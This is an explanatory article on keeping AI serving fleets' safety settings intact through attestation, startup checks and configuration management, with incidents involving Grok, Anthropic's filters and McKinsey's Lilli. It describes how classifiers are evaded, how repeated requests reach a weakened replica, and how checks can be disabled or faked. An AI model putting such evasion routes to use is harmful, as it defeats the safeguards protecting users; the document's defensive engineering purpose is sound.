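# Remote attestation and startup configuration checks for AI safety settings

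## What are safety settings, and where are they kept?

Companies that offer an AI model over the internet usually run many copies of the same serving software on many machines and spread incoming requests among them. Each running copy is a replica, and all the replicas that answer requests for one service make up its fleet. When a replica starts, it loads the model and the values that control how the service behaves. Safety settings are the values that determine whether or how a safety measure acts, such as the switch that turns a filter on or the score at which the filter blocks a request. The safety configuration is the complete set of safety settings that an operator has approved for one deployment.

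Test results for a model's safeguards apply to the public service only if every replica loads and keeps the configuration used in the tests. Any departure from the approved settings, accidental or deliberate, is called drift. Operators can look for drift with a startup check, which tests a replica's configuration each time it starts, before it accepts requests. They can also use remote attestation, in which a machine sends a distant party signed evidence of what it has loaded. Engineers developed much of remote attestation to keep customers' data private from whoever runs the machine, so a good deal of the evidence about the method comes from systems with a different purpose.

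### One request, step by step

A request first reaches a router, which picks a replica. Filtering can begin at this stage. Databricks, a data-platform company, lets its customers attach guardrails at the gateway and choose whether each one runs on the input or the output. A list of accounts exempt from certain filters is also a safety setting, since one wrong entry could remove a filter for that customer across the whole fleet. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards around the model Claude Opus 4, provides for exempting vetted customers from certain classifier actions.

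On the replica, an input classifier (usually a smaller model trained for the purpose) scores the prompt for harm. The blocking threshold is the score at which the system refuses. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* describes a scale from 0.0 to 1.0 on which a lower threshold blocks more but causes more false alarms. The direction is easy to get wrong because raising the number weakens the filter.

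If the prompt passes, the model receives it together with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. An output classifier then scores the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced this kind of paired input and output classifier. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could get past the pair by scattering a harmful request through innocent text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read alone. Their replacement scores the answer together with the prompt. In a later version, a classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes about a tenth of them to one that uses more.

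That design has a separate threshold for each of its two stages. Cunningham and colleagues set the second stage's threshold so that, used alone, it would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of their internal attack examples. An operator who checks only the second threshold could miss a serious fault, because exchanges that the first stage doesn't flag never reach the second.

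Finally, the replica writes a log. Anthropic uses offline monitors to examine traffic afterwards. These monitors have more time and computing power than the live classifiers and catch more, but they run too late to stop a particular answer. If logging is off, such monitors have no traffic to examine.

Other settings are easier to miss. A guardrail in DataRobot's software has a five-second timeout and a "bypass_on_timeout" option, which is off by default. Switching it on would let requests through whenever the guardrail times out, while the guardrail still appears as enabled. The classifier's version also matters. Fiddler, which sells monitoring tools, recalibrated its safety scores in release 26.13 so that 0.5 became the default threshold for all eleven of its harm dimensions. A threshold of 0.5 may have meant something different in the previous release, so recording the threshold without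 the classifier's version doesn't establish how strict the filter is.

Some safety settings are kept outside the replica, so checking a single replica does not cover them. Google's *Safety settings* describes thresholds for categories such as harassment, which the developer sends with each request. If the developer sends none, the default for Gemini 2.5 and later models is Off, but protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children, stay on and cannot be adjusted. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes thresholds that apply to a customer's whole organisation. Repeated high-risk requests lead to errors and a warning, and can lead to loss of access to the model. When customers choose the values, an operator can approve at most the permitted range in advance.

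### Where a setting can sit

The most stable place to keep safety settings is the software image, the packaged file of programs and libraries from which each replica starts. Operators often keep settings outside the image because rebuilding it to change one number is slow.

| Place | When a change takes effect | Does the image change? |
|---|---|---|
| Software image | After a new build and rollout | Yes |
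| Separate configuration file | At the next restart or reload | No |
| Environment variable | Usually at the next start | No |
| Remote flag service or database | At the next fetch, often with no restart | No |
| Memory only | At once, until the replica restarts | No |

An environment variable is a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. In Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, environment variables override the corresponding stored fields, including the block threshold. A reviewer could therefore read a threshold of 0.80 in the stored rule while the running system applied 0.99. The value that matters is the one in force after all overrides, which may not appear in any single file.

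A remote flag service is a central store from which running programs fetch their settings. Administrators of Slack, the workplace messaging service, control its AI content filters in a similar way, choosing Maximum, Default or None on a settings page. This is convenient, and it lets one person affect many programs or users with a single click. By contrast, when a value exists only in memory, someone with administrative access to one replica can change it on that replica alone, and no file will show the change.

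*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a service that needs separate checks for these places. Attestation covers the images, the startup commands and the mounts (outside storage the software can reach). The model's weights and configuration arrive in a separate download, and a loader compares them with known digests before the serving program may load the model. The service is designed for confidential computing, but the same distinction applies to safety settings, since approving the image does not verify what the replica fetches later.

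### Hashes, signatures, measurements and TEEs

A cryptographic hash, or digest, is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from any data. Any change to the data produces a different string, and nobody has a practical way to find two inputs that produce the same string. The hash of the safety configuration is called the configuration digest, and comparing two digests can replace comparing every setting.

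A digital signature shows who vouches for a piece of data. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that data.

A measurement is a hash of software or data that the machine records as it loads that software or data. It identifies what the machine loaded, whereas the hash of a file on disk identifies only what someone meant to load.

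A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that the host machine's operator should not be able to read or alter. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that a TEE encrypts data before storing it in memory, which is meant to protect data and code even from a compromised operating system. The hardware can also sign measurements, and remote attestation relies on those signatures.

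Designers choose how much a measurement covers. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) put a public guardrail and its configuration inside the measured program. The developer's own agent, which may include a private system prompt, is added afterwards and is not measured. A user can therefore confirm the guardrail but learns nothing about the prompt.

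Few customers can ask for such evidence today. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, rates the underlying hardware as production-grade at several cloud providers. It also finds that Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock do not expose TEE-protected inference to customers who call a model through them, and that Anthropic and OpenAI do not document confidential inference. (Anthropic did publish a research report on the technique in 2025, which Jin and colleagues cite.)

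### A fleet of 200 replicas

Consider a service with 200 replicas, one of which has drifted. The example is invented, and later sections return to it.

| Setting | Approved configuration | Drifted replica |
|---|---|---|
| Model digest | Approved value | Same |
| System-prompt digest | Approved value | Same |
| Input classifier | On | On |
| Output classifier | On | On |
| Blocking threshold | 0.80 | 0.99 |
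| Logging | On | On |

The drifted replica starts normally, raises no error, answers promptly and runs both classifiers on every request, so an inspector who checked only whether the classifiers were on would pass it. But when a prompt scores 0.90, the other 199 replicas refuse it, while the drifted one sends it to the model.

If one replica in 200 has drifted and the router picks replicas at random, a single attempt has a 0.5% chance of reaching the drifted one. Somebody who sends the same prompt 100 times has a chance of 1 − (199/200)^100, or about 39%, of reaching it at least once, and after 139 attempts the odds are better than even. A limit on the whole account might stop the sender first, but nothing on the replicas would.

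Fleet-wide statistics are unlikely to expose the fault either. In a trial alongside the live service, the production system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, a million requests produce about 500 blocks. Even if the drifted replica blocked nothing, the total would fall by two or three, while chance alone moves it by about 22 in either direction. The configuration digest, by contrast, changes when 0.80 becomes 0.99.

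### Four causes of drift

The simplest cause is a mistake, such as when an engineer raises a threshold for a test and forgets to reset it, or a new machine starts from an old configuration file. Such mistakes can grow large because nothing stops working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse at Anthropic, which had published detailed plans for those filters. Anthropic disclosed such failures partly to prompt other developers to check their own systems. An outside observer could not have told whether the setting had been forgotten or the chats had been deliberately exempted.

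An insider can use legitimate access to make a change that nobody approved. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and said that someone had circumvented its code review for prompt changes. The Decoder adds that xAI had given a similar explanation for an incident that February. Both accounts rest on the company's own statements. If they are accurate, xAI's review process did not stop the altered prompt from reaching the public.

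An intruder with no legitimate access may also be able to change system prompts. In February 2026 the security company CodeWall used an autonomous agent to attack Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consultancy McKinsey. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that the agent gained write access to the production database, which also held the system prompts. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* gives the number of writable prompts as 95. CodeWall says an attacker could have rewritten them without deploying any code, but does not report having done so. McKinsey closed the unprotected access points within days. CodeWall sells this kind of testing and has an interest in a dramatic account, but the weakness it describes follows directly from storing the prompts in the production database.

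The fourth cause is a host or customer who runs the model on its own machines. Anthropic says that its live classifiers are consistent across third-party environments, and it requires partners there to match its security controls, including integrity verification. These requirements are contractual and do not show what a partner's servers have loaded. Jin and colleagues trust the operator less, and consider the case where the developer running an agent skips or misconfigures the guardrail it advertises.

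### Four moments for a check

An operator can check settings at installation, at every startup, and while the replica is running. The loader in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* checks them at every startup. *AttestLLM* (2025), a design for models on other people's devices, checks the model as it runs. At an adjustable interval of generated tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces), it copies randomly chosen layers of the model into a TEE and looks for a watermark. This check would miss a changed threshold, because it tests only the model's weights, which the change would not affect.

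The last possibility is to check each answer, as Jin and colleagues do by attaching signed evidence to individual responses. Producing the evidence took about 98 milliseconds, in addition to a slowdown of 25% to 38% from running the guardrail and the agent inside the TEE.

Where a setting is kept determines when a check can catch a change to it. If somebody changes the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99 in the configuration file, the next startup check will find the change. If they change it only in memory at noon, the morning's startup check has already run, and the next restart restores 0.80 before the startup check runs again. Only a check between noon and that restart, or one for each answer, could catch the change.

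Running a check at the right time doesn't help if the person responsible for the drift also controls the check. When the drift is a mistake, such as a forgotten test value, no one is tampering with the check. An operator's own checks are then enough if they cover the right settings at the right time. They can also work against an intruder with limited access. If someone had rewritten Lilli's prompts, comparing them with digests stored outside that database could have exposed the change, provided the comparison ran each time the platform fetched a prompt. An intruder who gains administrative control of the replica can turn off the comparison or fake its result. An insider with the same rights can do this too, unless a second person must approve changes to the check.

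A host or customer who owns the machine controls the settings, the checking script and the report that the script sends back. The operator has the same control over its own machines, which matters when a customer or regulator doubts the operator. In these cases, the evidence needs to be signed with a key that the party being checked cannot reach, which is why the key is kept in hardware. When Jin and colleagues altered a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement failed to match in all ten trials. Users of their system still have to trust Amazon, whose cloud hardware and software take the measurement and protect the key.

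## Why does a check at installation not ensure that settings persist?

Suppose that an engineer installs the fleet of 200 replicas on 1 March, compares every replica's configuration digest with the approved one and finds 200 matches. On 1 June a customer asks whether the blocking threshold is still 0.80. To answer from the March result, the engineer has to reason as follows:

1. On 1 March the loaded settings matched the approved ones.
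2. Nothing changed them between 1 March and 1 June.
3. So on 1 June they still match.

The check at installation establishes only that the settings were correct at that time. The claim that they stayed correct over the next three months, when nobody checked them, needs separate evidence that nothing could have changed them, or that nothing did even though something could have.

Repeating the check on 1 June would show the fleet's state on that day, but not in the weeks before it. If someone raised the threshold to 0.99 on 10 April and restored it on 12 April, the digests would match at both checks, even though the service had answered two days of requests with a weaker filter.

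### Time of check and time of use

A setting can change between the time someone checks it and the time a program relies on it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) problem. A serving system uses its blocking threshold every time a classifier scores a prompt, so months of requests may depend on a single check at installation.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) defines the problem formally for very small embedded computers, such as the sensors that measure a city's energy consumption. The verifier (the party that compares a device's evidence with expected values) picks a starting time t0 and requests evidence at some later time. For assurance about the past two hours, the verifier sets t0 two hours before the request. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the evidence even though the device's program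 memory differed from the expected contents at some point since t0. A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Ordinary attestation fails this test because it measures memory only when the request arrives.

In their example, an attacker makes a sensor report false readings and restores the original program just before the scheduled measurement. An unpredictable schedule doesn't help much, because the malicious software can watch the channel that carries the request and erase itself when it detects one. A host who runs a model on its own machines would be in a similar position, because it could also see the request arrive. The definition needs one adjustment before it fits safety settings. It covers program memory but not data memory, and a threshold that a program reads from a configuration file is data. A scheme carried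 over unchanged could satisfy the definition and still miss a change in the threshold from 0.80 to 0.99.

*Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, uses the same name for a related attack. The attacker obtains a valid response before altering the device, then sends that response at the verifier's next check. The common remedy is a nonce, a fresh random number that the device must work into its response, so old responses fail. A nonce shows that the response is new, but it doesn't prevent or reveal later changes to the device. The basic protocol that De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon start from already includes a nonce and still has this gap.

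AI servers can have the same gap. NVIDIA, whose chips can supply attestation evidence, describes the exchange as "typically a one-time startup event".

### What can change a setting after the check

At least eight kinds of event, most of them routine, can make the second line of the argument false. Much of the public detail about how large services handle such changes comes from Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

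The most far-reaching way to change settings after installation is a configuration push, in which a central system sends new values to the whole fleet. In Meta's podcast interview *Configurations* (2026), a company engineer says that a change regularly reaches every server in five seconds or less. If the new file contains 0.99, all 200 replicas drift together. A hot reload is the local equivalent, in which the program rereads its configuration file without restarting. If an engineer edits the file to adjust the logging, the reload may also apply a threshold that a colleague left there last week. A remote flag can change the value without anyone touching the replica's files.

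Emergency overrides are harder to keep track of, because people make them in a hurry. *Holistic Configuration Management at Facebook* (acolyer, 2015), a blog summary of a paper by Tang and colleagues, describes how Facebook could change a configuration in an emergency to turn off features that used a lot of computing power. An output classifier also uses computing power, so an operator short of capacity might turn it off and forget to turn it back on.

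Overrides can also affect single machines. *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale*, a post by a Meta engineer on @Scale, describes how developers tested a change by overriding the value on one machine out of twelve, watching it for a while and then removing the override. A developer who forgot to remove the override would leave one machine with a different value from the rest, much like the one drifted replica in 200. A direct write to memory has a similar effect.

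The other three events involve a newly started replica. A restart may load a different image, for instance if the deployment instructions identify the image by a label such as "latest" and that label now points to a newer build. A restart can also apply an old change, because some values take effect only when a program starts. One of the Meta engineers calls these values the riskiest and hardest to test. Meta's gradual rollouts do not always restart the program, so a fault in such a value may not appear until much later.

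Automatic scaling starts extra replicas when demand rises. If the template for new replicas sets the threshold to 0.99, they start with the wrong value while the original 200 remain correct. Even the first line of the argument is false for these new replicas, because they did not exist on 1 March and nobody checked them.

A rollback returns the service to an earlier version after a fault in the new one. If the operator had lowered the threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 along with the new version, the rollback may restore 0.90. Old values can also return without a deliberate rollback. Facebook's servers kept a copy of their configuration on disk, and applications could keep using that copy, even if outdated, when the central system failed. This kept the website running, as intended, but a server in that state could not receive a correction to a safety setting.

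Some configuration errors are obvious. @Scale's *Safe Change Management in Meta Data Centers* (2024) lists an outage in October 2021, when a change to the network configuration took down all of Meta's services. Companies have designed their defences largely to catch failures of this kind. Facebook, for example, tried new configurations on about 20 servers, then on a cluster of thousands, and compared measures such as how often users clicked on links. A replica with a threshold of 0.99 could easily pass such a test.

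Facebook also ran validators, automatic rules that reject forbidden values before a change goes out. A validator that rejected any threshold above 0.80 would stop a bad push. But someone has to write that rule beforehand, and a change made directly in memory would bypass it.

### How often large services change their configuration

According to acolyer's summary, thousands of Facebook engineers were updating the site's configuration thousands of times a day in 2015. For Meta's mobile apps, whose settings the company controls remotely, *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 2,700 changes to parameter values on an average workday. Developers committed configuration changes to these apps about 15 times as often as code changes. For servers, the @Scale post reports several sets of changes per second at peak, and that over 99% of Meta's services take their running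 configuration from one central system. In the 2026 interview, an engineer put the current volume at "thousands, tens of thousands" of changes every hour, made by people and by automation.

That last figure comes from a remark in conversation, and the sources count different things (updates, parameter values, sets of changes), so they don't yield a growth rate. The sources also describe only one company, and many of the changes concern experiments, traffic routing and product features. A few are closer to safety settings. In 2015, for example, Facebook's configuration determined which monitoring data the company collected and what counted as an anomaly, so a faulty change there could have kept staff from detecting bad changes.

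### An illustrative calculation

A service that changes much less often might have 20 configuration changes a week, each with a 0.1% chance of silently altering a safety setting. Both numbers are made up for illustration.

Over a year the service goes through 20 × 52 = 1,040 changes. The chance that any one of them leaves the safety settings alone is 0.999, so the chance that all of them do is

0.999^1040 ≈ 0.35, or about 35%.

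There is therefore a 65% chance that at least one change altered a safety setting during the year. The chance passes 50% at the 693rd change, in the 35th week.

The chance of a year without an alteration depends heavily on the assumed error rate. It rises to about 90% at an error rate of 0.01% per change and falls to about 0.003% at 1%. The number of changes matters just as much. With 2,700 changes a day, the figure from Guo and colleagues, even a one-in-a-million chance of error per change would leave only about a 51% chance of 250 workdays without an alteration.

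Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the changes are independent, so that an error in one doesn't affect the chance of an error in another. But mistakes tend to cluster. For example, a faulty template can spoil every change that engineers make from it until someone notices. In an extreme case, where errors always hit all 20 of a week's changes together, the chance of a year without errors would be 0.999^52, or about 95%. The expected number of bad changes would still be about one a year.

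The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant. The risk may rise during an outage, when engineers skip reviews to restore service, and fall after an incident, when everyone is more careful. Deliberate changes don't fit the model, since an insider who decides to weaken a filter isn't acting at random. The 35% figure is the chance that no alteration happened during the year. The chance that the settings are correct on the last day would be somewhat higher, because a later change may repair an earlier one.

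### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's statements about Grok are first-hand accounts of instructions changing while a service was running. The company's statement on the "white genocide" episode, which appears in full in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, dates the change to about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Someone modified the prompt of the bot that answers posts on the social network X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The statement has no end time, so it doesn't establish how long the altered prompt was in use.

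xAI made three promises. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and it would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review. It would also set up a round-the-clock team to respond to bad answers that automated systems missed.

In the earlier incident, in February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's founder, and President Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025), an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had pushed an unapproved change to the prompt.

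The next incident had a different cause. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI says that an update to "an upstream code path" went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and unexpectedly brought back instructions that the company had meant to retire. Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed the problem the next morning, and the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot.

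xAI then ran experiments to find out which instructions were responsible. It identified several lines, including one that told Grok to reply to a post "just like a human" and keep it engaging. The company says that it removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

In May, a person had edited Grok's prompt, but in July, according to xAI, a change to other software altered the instructions Grok received. Requiring a second reviewer for every prompt edit might not have caught the July change, because there may have been no prompt edit to review.

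The public record that xAI had promised in May did not reveal the problem either. Willison (2025), who blogs about AI software, searched the history of the published prompts for one of the lines that xAI blamed and could not find it. xAI was updating that history by hand, which Willison called "clearly not adequate for the job". He recommended updating it automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt.

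The history did contain a change from the same week. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend xAI had added a public instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Willison at first suspected that line, which was reasonable. If xAI's later explanation is correct, anyone who relied on the public record would have blamed the wrong change.

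That explanation rests on xAI's own tests. Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, thought it credulous to blame the whole episode on a prompt, since a small edit does not push other models into Nazism. He may well be right that the model itself was part of the problem. But he was questioning how much harm the instructions did, not xAI's account of how they changed.

The Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025) asked the company which checks it had put in place after May. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI was still publishing its prompts regularly that November. Regular publication is useful to outsiders, but it doesn't establish that the servers have loaded the published text.

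### Three ways to supply the missing premise

An operator can make the settings unchangeable, check them again, or make every change leave a record.

The first approach supports the stronger claim, that nothing could have changed the settings. The operator builds the threshold into the software image, makes that part of the image read-only and gives the program no way to override it. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon consider the extreme version for their small devices, keeping all the code in read-only memory, but reject it because it would also prevent legitimate updates. A model operator would have a similar problem if attackers found a new way around the classifiers, because lowering the threshold would require a new image and a full rollout. This protection also lasts only as long as the replica does, since the next one may start from a different image.

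Checking again, the second approach, confirms that the settings are correct at more moments and shortens the time for which drift can go unnoticed. A nightly check at midnight that covered Grok's complete instructions could have exposed the July change after one hour instead of sixteen. Some gap between checks always remains, and making it very small takes up much of the processing time on weak hardware. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon give an example in which measuring 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million processor cycles, about half a second on a typical device. To catch malware that needs a million cycles to get in, do its work and erase itself, the device must run checks so often that its real task gets less than 22% of the processor's time. A server can hash a short configuration file with a far smaller share of its processing time, but somebody with the right access can also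 change a value and restore it in well under a second.

The third approach leaves changes possible, and the operator relies on evidence that none occurred. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon built a small hardware component that detects any write to program memory and stores the time of the latest one where no software can alter it. The device's evidence covers both this time and the memory contents. The verifier accepts the evidence only if the contents are right and the last change came before t0. Malware that erases itself is still detected, because erasing requires a write to memory, which updates the stored time. Restarting the device also updates the time, so an attacker cannot avoid the record by reprogramming the chip over a cable. For devices without a clock, a second version stores the verifier's latest random number instead of the time.

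They proved the design secure and tested it on a simple microcontroller with a few kilobytes of memory. A model server is harder to cover because its settings may come from several places, and if the record omits one of them, someone could change settings there without the change being recorded. The person who makes a change must also be unable to bypass the record. xAI's public prompt history met neither requirement in July 2025.

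## What does a configuration check at startup do?

Unlike a check at installation, a startup check also covers the new replicas that restarts, automatic scaling and rollbacks put into service.

### The check, step by step

A full check has six steps. The replica runs them in order and stops at the first failure.

1. Fetch the configuration. The replica reads the settings from every place that supplies them, applies the overrides and lists the values that the safety measures will actually use.
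2. Verify the signature and version. An authorised person must have signed the configuration file, and its version number must not be lower than the oldest one that the operator still allows.
3. Validate types and ranges. The blocking threshold, for example, must be a number between 0.0 and 1.0.
4. Compare digests. The replica hashes the values from step 1 and compares the result with the approved configuration digest.
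5. Test each safety measure. The replica sends the input classifier a prompt that it should block, does the same for the output classifier with a harmful answer, and confirms that both events appear in the log.
6. Report ready. Only now may the router send requests.

The version number matters because an old signature remains valid. Last year's configuration, with a threshold of 0.90, would still pass a check of the signature alone.

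The numbers 0.8 and 0.80 are equal, but as text they produce different digests, so the operator must choose one way to write each value and one order for the settings. The approved digest must also be stored where the people who edit the settings cannot change it. If it is in the same folder as the configuration, whoever changes the threshold can replace the digest too.

### The drifted replica

Suppose the signed file on the drifted replica still contains 0.80, but an environment variable left over from a test overrides it with 0.99. The replica would stop at the digest comparison, but the table also shows the results it would get if it continued.

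| Step | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch | Pass | The replica can read the file and the variable |
| Signature and version | Pass | Nobody has changed the signed file |
| Types and ranges | Pass | 0.99 lies between 0.0 and 1.0 |
| Digest | Fail | The replica hashes 0.99, while the approved digest comes from 0.80 |
| Test prompt that scores 0.998 | Pass | Either threshold blocks it |
| Test prompt that scores 0.90 | Fail | It reaches the model |

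The digest comparison detects the override here only because the digest covers the values after overrides. A digest of the file alone would still match. If someone had edited the file, the replica would have stopped at step 2 because the signature would no longer match.

To check a classifier's threshold, it is better to use two test prompts, one that scores slightly above the approved value and one that scores slightly below it. If the classifier blocks a prompt that scores 0.82 and passes one that scores 0.78, the threshold must lie between those scores. A flagrantly harmful prompt is less useful because it scores close to 1, so the classifier would block it at almost any threshold. The operator has to choose new prompts whenever a new version of the classifier changes the scores.

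A test prompt can also expose faults outside the configuration file if it takes the same route as real requests. For example, according to The Next Web, a flag meant only for internal use turned off both blocking and logging in Anthropic's bioweapon filters for traffic from the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. Both stayed off for that traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. A known-bad prompt sent through one of those platforms would probably have revealed the problem on the first day, but one sent through the public service would not have, because the filters there were working.

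### Legal values and approved values

A range check establishes that a value is valid, meaning that the software allows it, while a digest comparison establishes that it is the value the operator approved. The threshold of 0.99 would pass the range check but fail the digest comparison because the operator did not approve it.

If the person approving the configuration types 80 instead of 0.80, only the range check catches the mistake. The digest of the mistyped configuration becomes the approved digest, so every replica matches it.

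A narrower range lets fewer unapproved values through, but a rule that allowed only values from 0.70 to 0.80 would still accept an unapproved 0.75.

### Secure boot and measured boot

Computers have two established ways to check software at startup. In secure boot, each program in the startup sequence verifies the next program's signature and runs that program only if the signature is approved. In measured boot, each program records a hash of the next one and then runs it whatever the hash is. Measured boot doesn't block any software by itself, so someone has to compare the recorded hashes with the expected values and act on any difference.

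The drifted replica passes secure boot because its signed software has not changed. In measured boot, its record would differ from the other 199 replicas' records only if the machine also measured the active settings, including the environment variable.

Operators can use both approaches for settings too. A replica refuses to serve if its configuration digest is wrong, and it sends the digest to a central log each time it starts. If the operator later discovers that it approved a bad configuration, it can use the log to find the replicas that started with it.

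### What ordinary software leaves unchecked

Many programs check far less than this. In *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016) examined six widely used systems: the data-storage and processing systems HDFS, YARN and HBase, the web server Apache, the database MySQL and the web proxy Squid. They selected 182 parameters that affect reliability, such as those for backups, error logs and switching to a standby machine.

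For each parameter, the study compared the code that checks it at startup with the code that later uses it, looking for errors that would pass the check but cause a failure later. The researchers then confirmed each suspected gap by experiment. To test HDFS, for example, they entered a wrong value, started the system, killed its active main server and watched whether the standby took over.

The share of parameters with no dedicated startup check ranged from 14.0% in MySQL to 93.2% in HDFS. Some errors in these parameters would still surface at startup, because the program uses the values while it starts. But for 37 of the 182 parameters, neither a dedicated check nor use at startup would catch every error. The developers confirmed or fixed 11 of these after Xu and colleagues reported them.

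Some configuration errors stay hidden until the software needs the setting. In one case, a Squid configuration named a program that did not exist, which Squid needed only when it rotated its logs. The server started normally and ran for days before it hung for more than seven hours. Finding the cause took 48 hours. In the customer records of a large storage company, hidden errors made up 47.6% of all configuration problems but 75% of the most severe ones.

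A change to a safety setting can stay hidden in the same way. DataRobot's "bypass_on_timeout" option has no effect until a guardrail times out. Even a well-chosen test prompt would therefore not reveal that someone had switched it on, but a digest that covers the option would.

Xu and colleagues also built a tool, PCheck, that writes startup checks automatically. It finds the instructions in a program that use a setting and runs copies of them at the end of startup, replacing any that would alter files or affect other systems. If a copy produces an error, PCheck reports the setting. PCheck waits until the end of startup because some servers start with administrator rights and give them up before they accept requests. A check that ran with those rights might be able to write to a log that the server can't write to once it has given them up.

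PCheck caught 44 of 58 real errors, or 76%. It found all 20 errors of type, format or range, but only 14 of 19 wrong file paths and 10 of 19 errors of other kinds. The overall figure may slightly overstate how well the tool works, since 37 of the 58 errors came from the study that inspired its design. PCheck caught 15 of the 21 errors from earlier research, or 71%. In 830 configuration files from mailing lists and forums, it found 282 real errors and raised three false alarms. The checks took less than a second each time a system started.

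However, PCheck would probably miss a threshold of 0.99. It generates no check for many numbers and on/off values that a program uses only to choose between two normal actions, which is how a program uses a blocking threshold. Xu and colleagues say the tool cannot detect "legal misconfigurations", whose values are valid but do not produce the behaviour the operator intended.

*Automated Reasoning and Detection of Specious Configuration in Large Systems* (Hu, Huang and Huang, 2020) addresses part of this gap with a method for finding valid settings that make a system unexpectedly slow. The method uses symbolic execution, which analyses a program with symbols in place of specific values and so covers many possible settings at once. But a classifier runs at the same speed with a threshold of 0.99 as with 0.80, so a search for slow settings would not find the fault.

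None of the systems that Xu and colleagues examined serves AI models, and they chose parameters that they expected to be prone to hidden errors. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often AI services leave safety settings unchecked. Their work is still relevant because AI services, like the systems they examined, can start and run normally with a wrong value in a rarely used setting.

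### Readiness probes and admission rules

Operators can build a startup check into Kubernetes, an open-source system that runs packaged programs called containers across many machines. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes tests, called probes, that an agent on each machine runs on its containers. If a container fails its startup probe, the agent kills it and usually restarts it. If a container fails its readiness probe, it keeps running but receives no traffic.

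A readiness probe suits the drifted replica better. Restarting would not help if the leftover environment variable is part of the deployment instructions, because the new container would load 0.99 again. A readiness probe keeps the replica out of service while engineers inspect it.

The operator decides what the probe tests. The probe can run a command that performs the first five steps and exits with code 0 if they succeed, or it can request a web address on the replica that returns a success code only after those steps have succeeded. The default time limit is one second, so a check that sends prompts to classifiers may need a longer one.

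An ordinary probe establishes much less than a configuration check. Kubernetes counts a missing probe as a success. A probe that opens a network connection succeeds if the port is open. A web probe checks only the status code, so a page that displayed a threshold of 0.99 would pass as long as it came with a success code.

Admission rules apply earlier, when someone asks Kubernetes to create or change a deployment. Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* includes one example rule that checks validity, by requiring the number of replicas to stay at or below a stored maximum, and another that checks approval, by requiring a field to equal a stored value. A rule like the second could compare the threshold in the deployment's environment variables with 0.80 and reject the drifted replica before it starts. It would not catch a value that the replica fetches later from a flag service.

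The rules have their own settings, which can make them ineffective. A rule does nothing until an administrator binds it to some part of the system. The binding may reject a bad request, or only issue a warning or record the problem. If the stored value is missing, the administrator's choice of "Allow" or "Deny" determines whether the request passes. An operator that relies on admission rules should therefore include these choices in the safety configuration.

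### Failing closed or open

When a replica fails or cannot complete its startup check, the operator can have it refuse requests (failing closed) or accept them anyway (failing open).

If only one of the 200 replicas has drifted, failing closed removes just 0.5% of the service's capacity. A shared fault is much more disruptive. If the server that supplies the approved digest goes down, running replicas continue but new ones cannot start, so the fleet cannot grow with demand or replace failed machines. If a configuration push sets the threshold to 0.99 everywhere and all 200 replicas restart together, they all fail the check and the whole service stops. Restarting ten at a time would limit the loss to 5%, provided the rollout halts when the first ten fail.

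Failing open avoids these outages, but any replica that starts while the check is unavailable could have the wrong threshold. It also lets an attacker bypass the check by disabling it. Kubernetes (2022) points out that failing closed prevents this kind of bypass for admission controls.

Software makers have chosen different defaults for what happens when a check cannot run. Kubernetes can ask an outside service, called a webhook, to approve each request. *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains that webhooks fail closed by default, so Kubernetes may reject acceptable requests while the outside service is down. For webhooks that modify requests, the guide recommends failing open, which lets requests through, and having a separate control check the final result.

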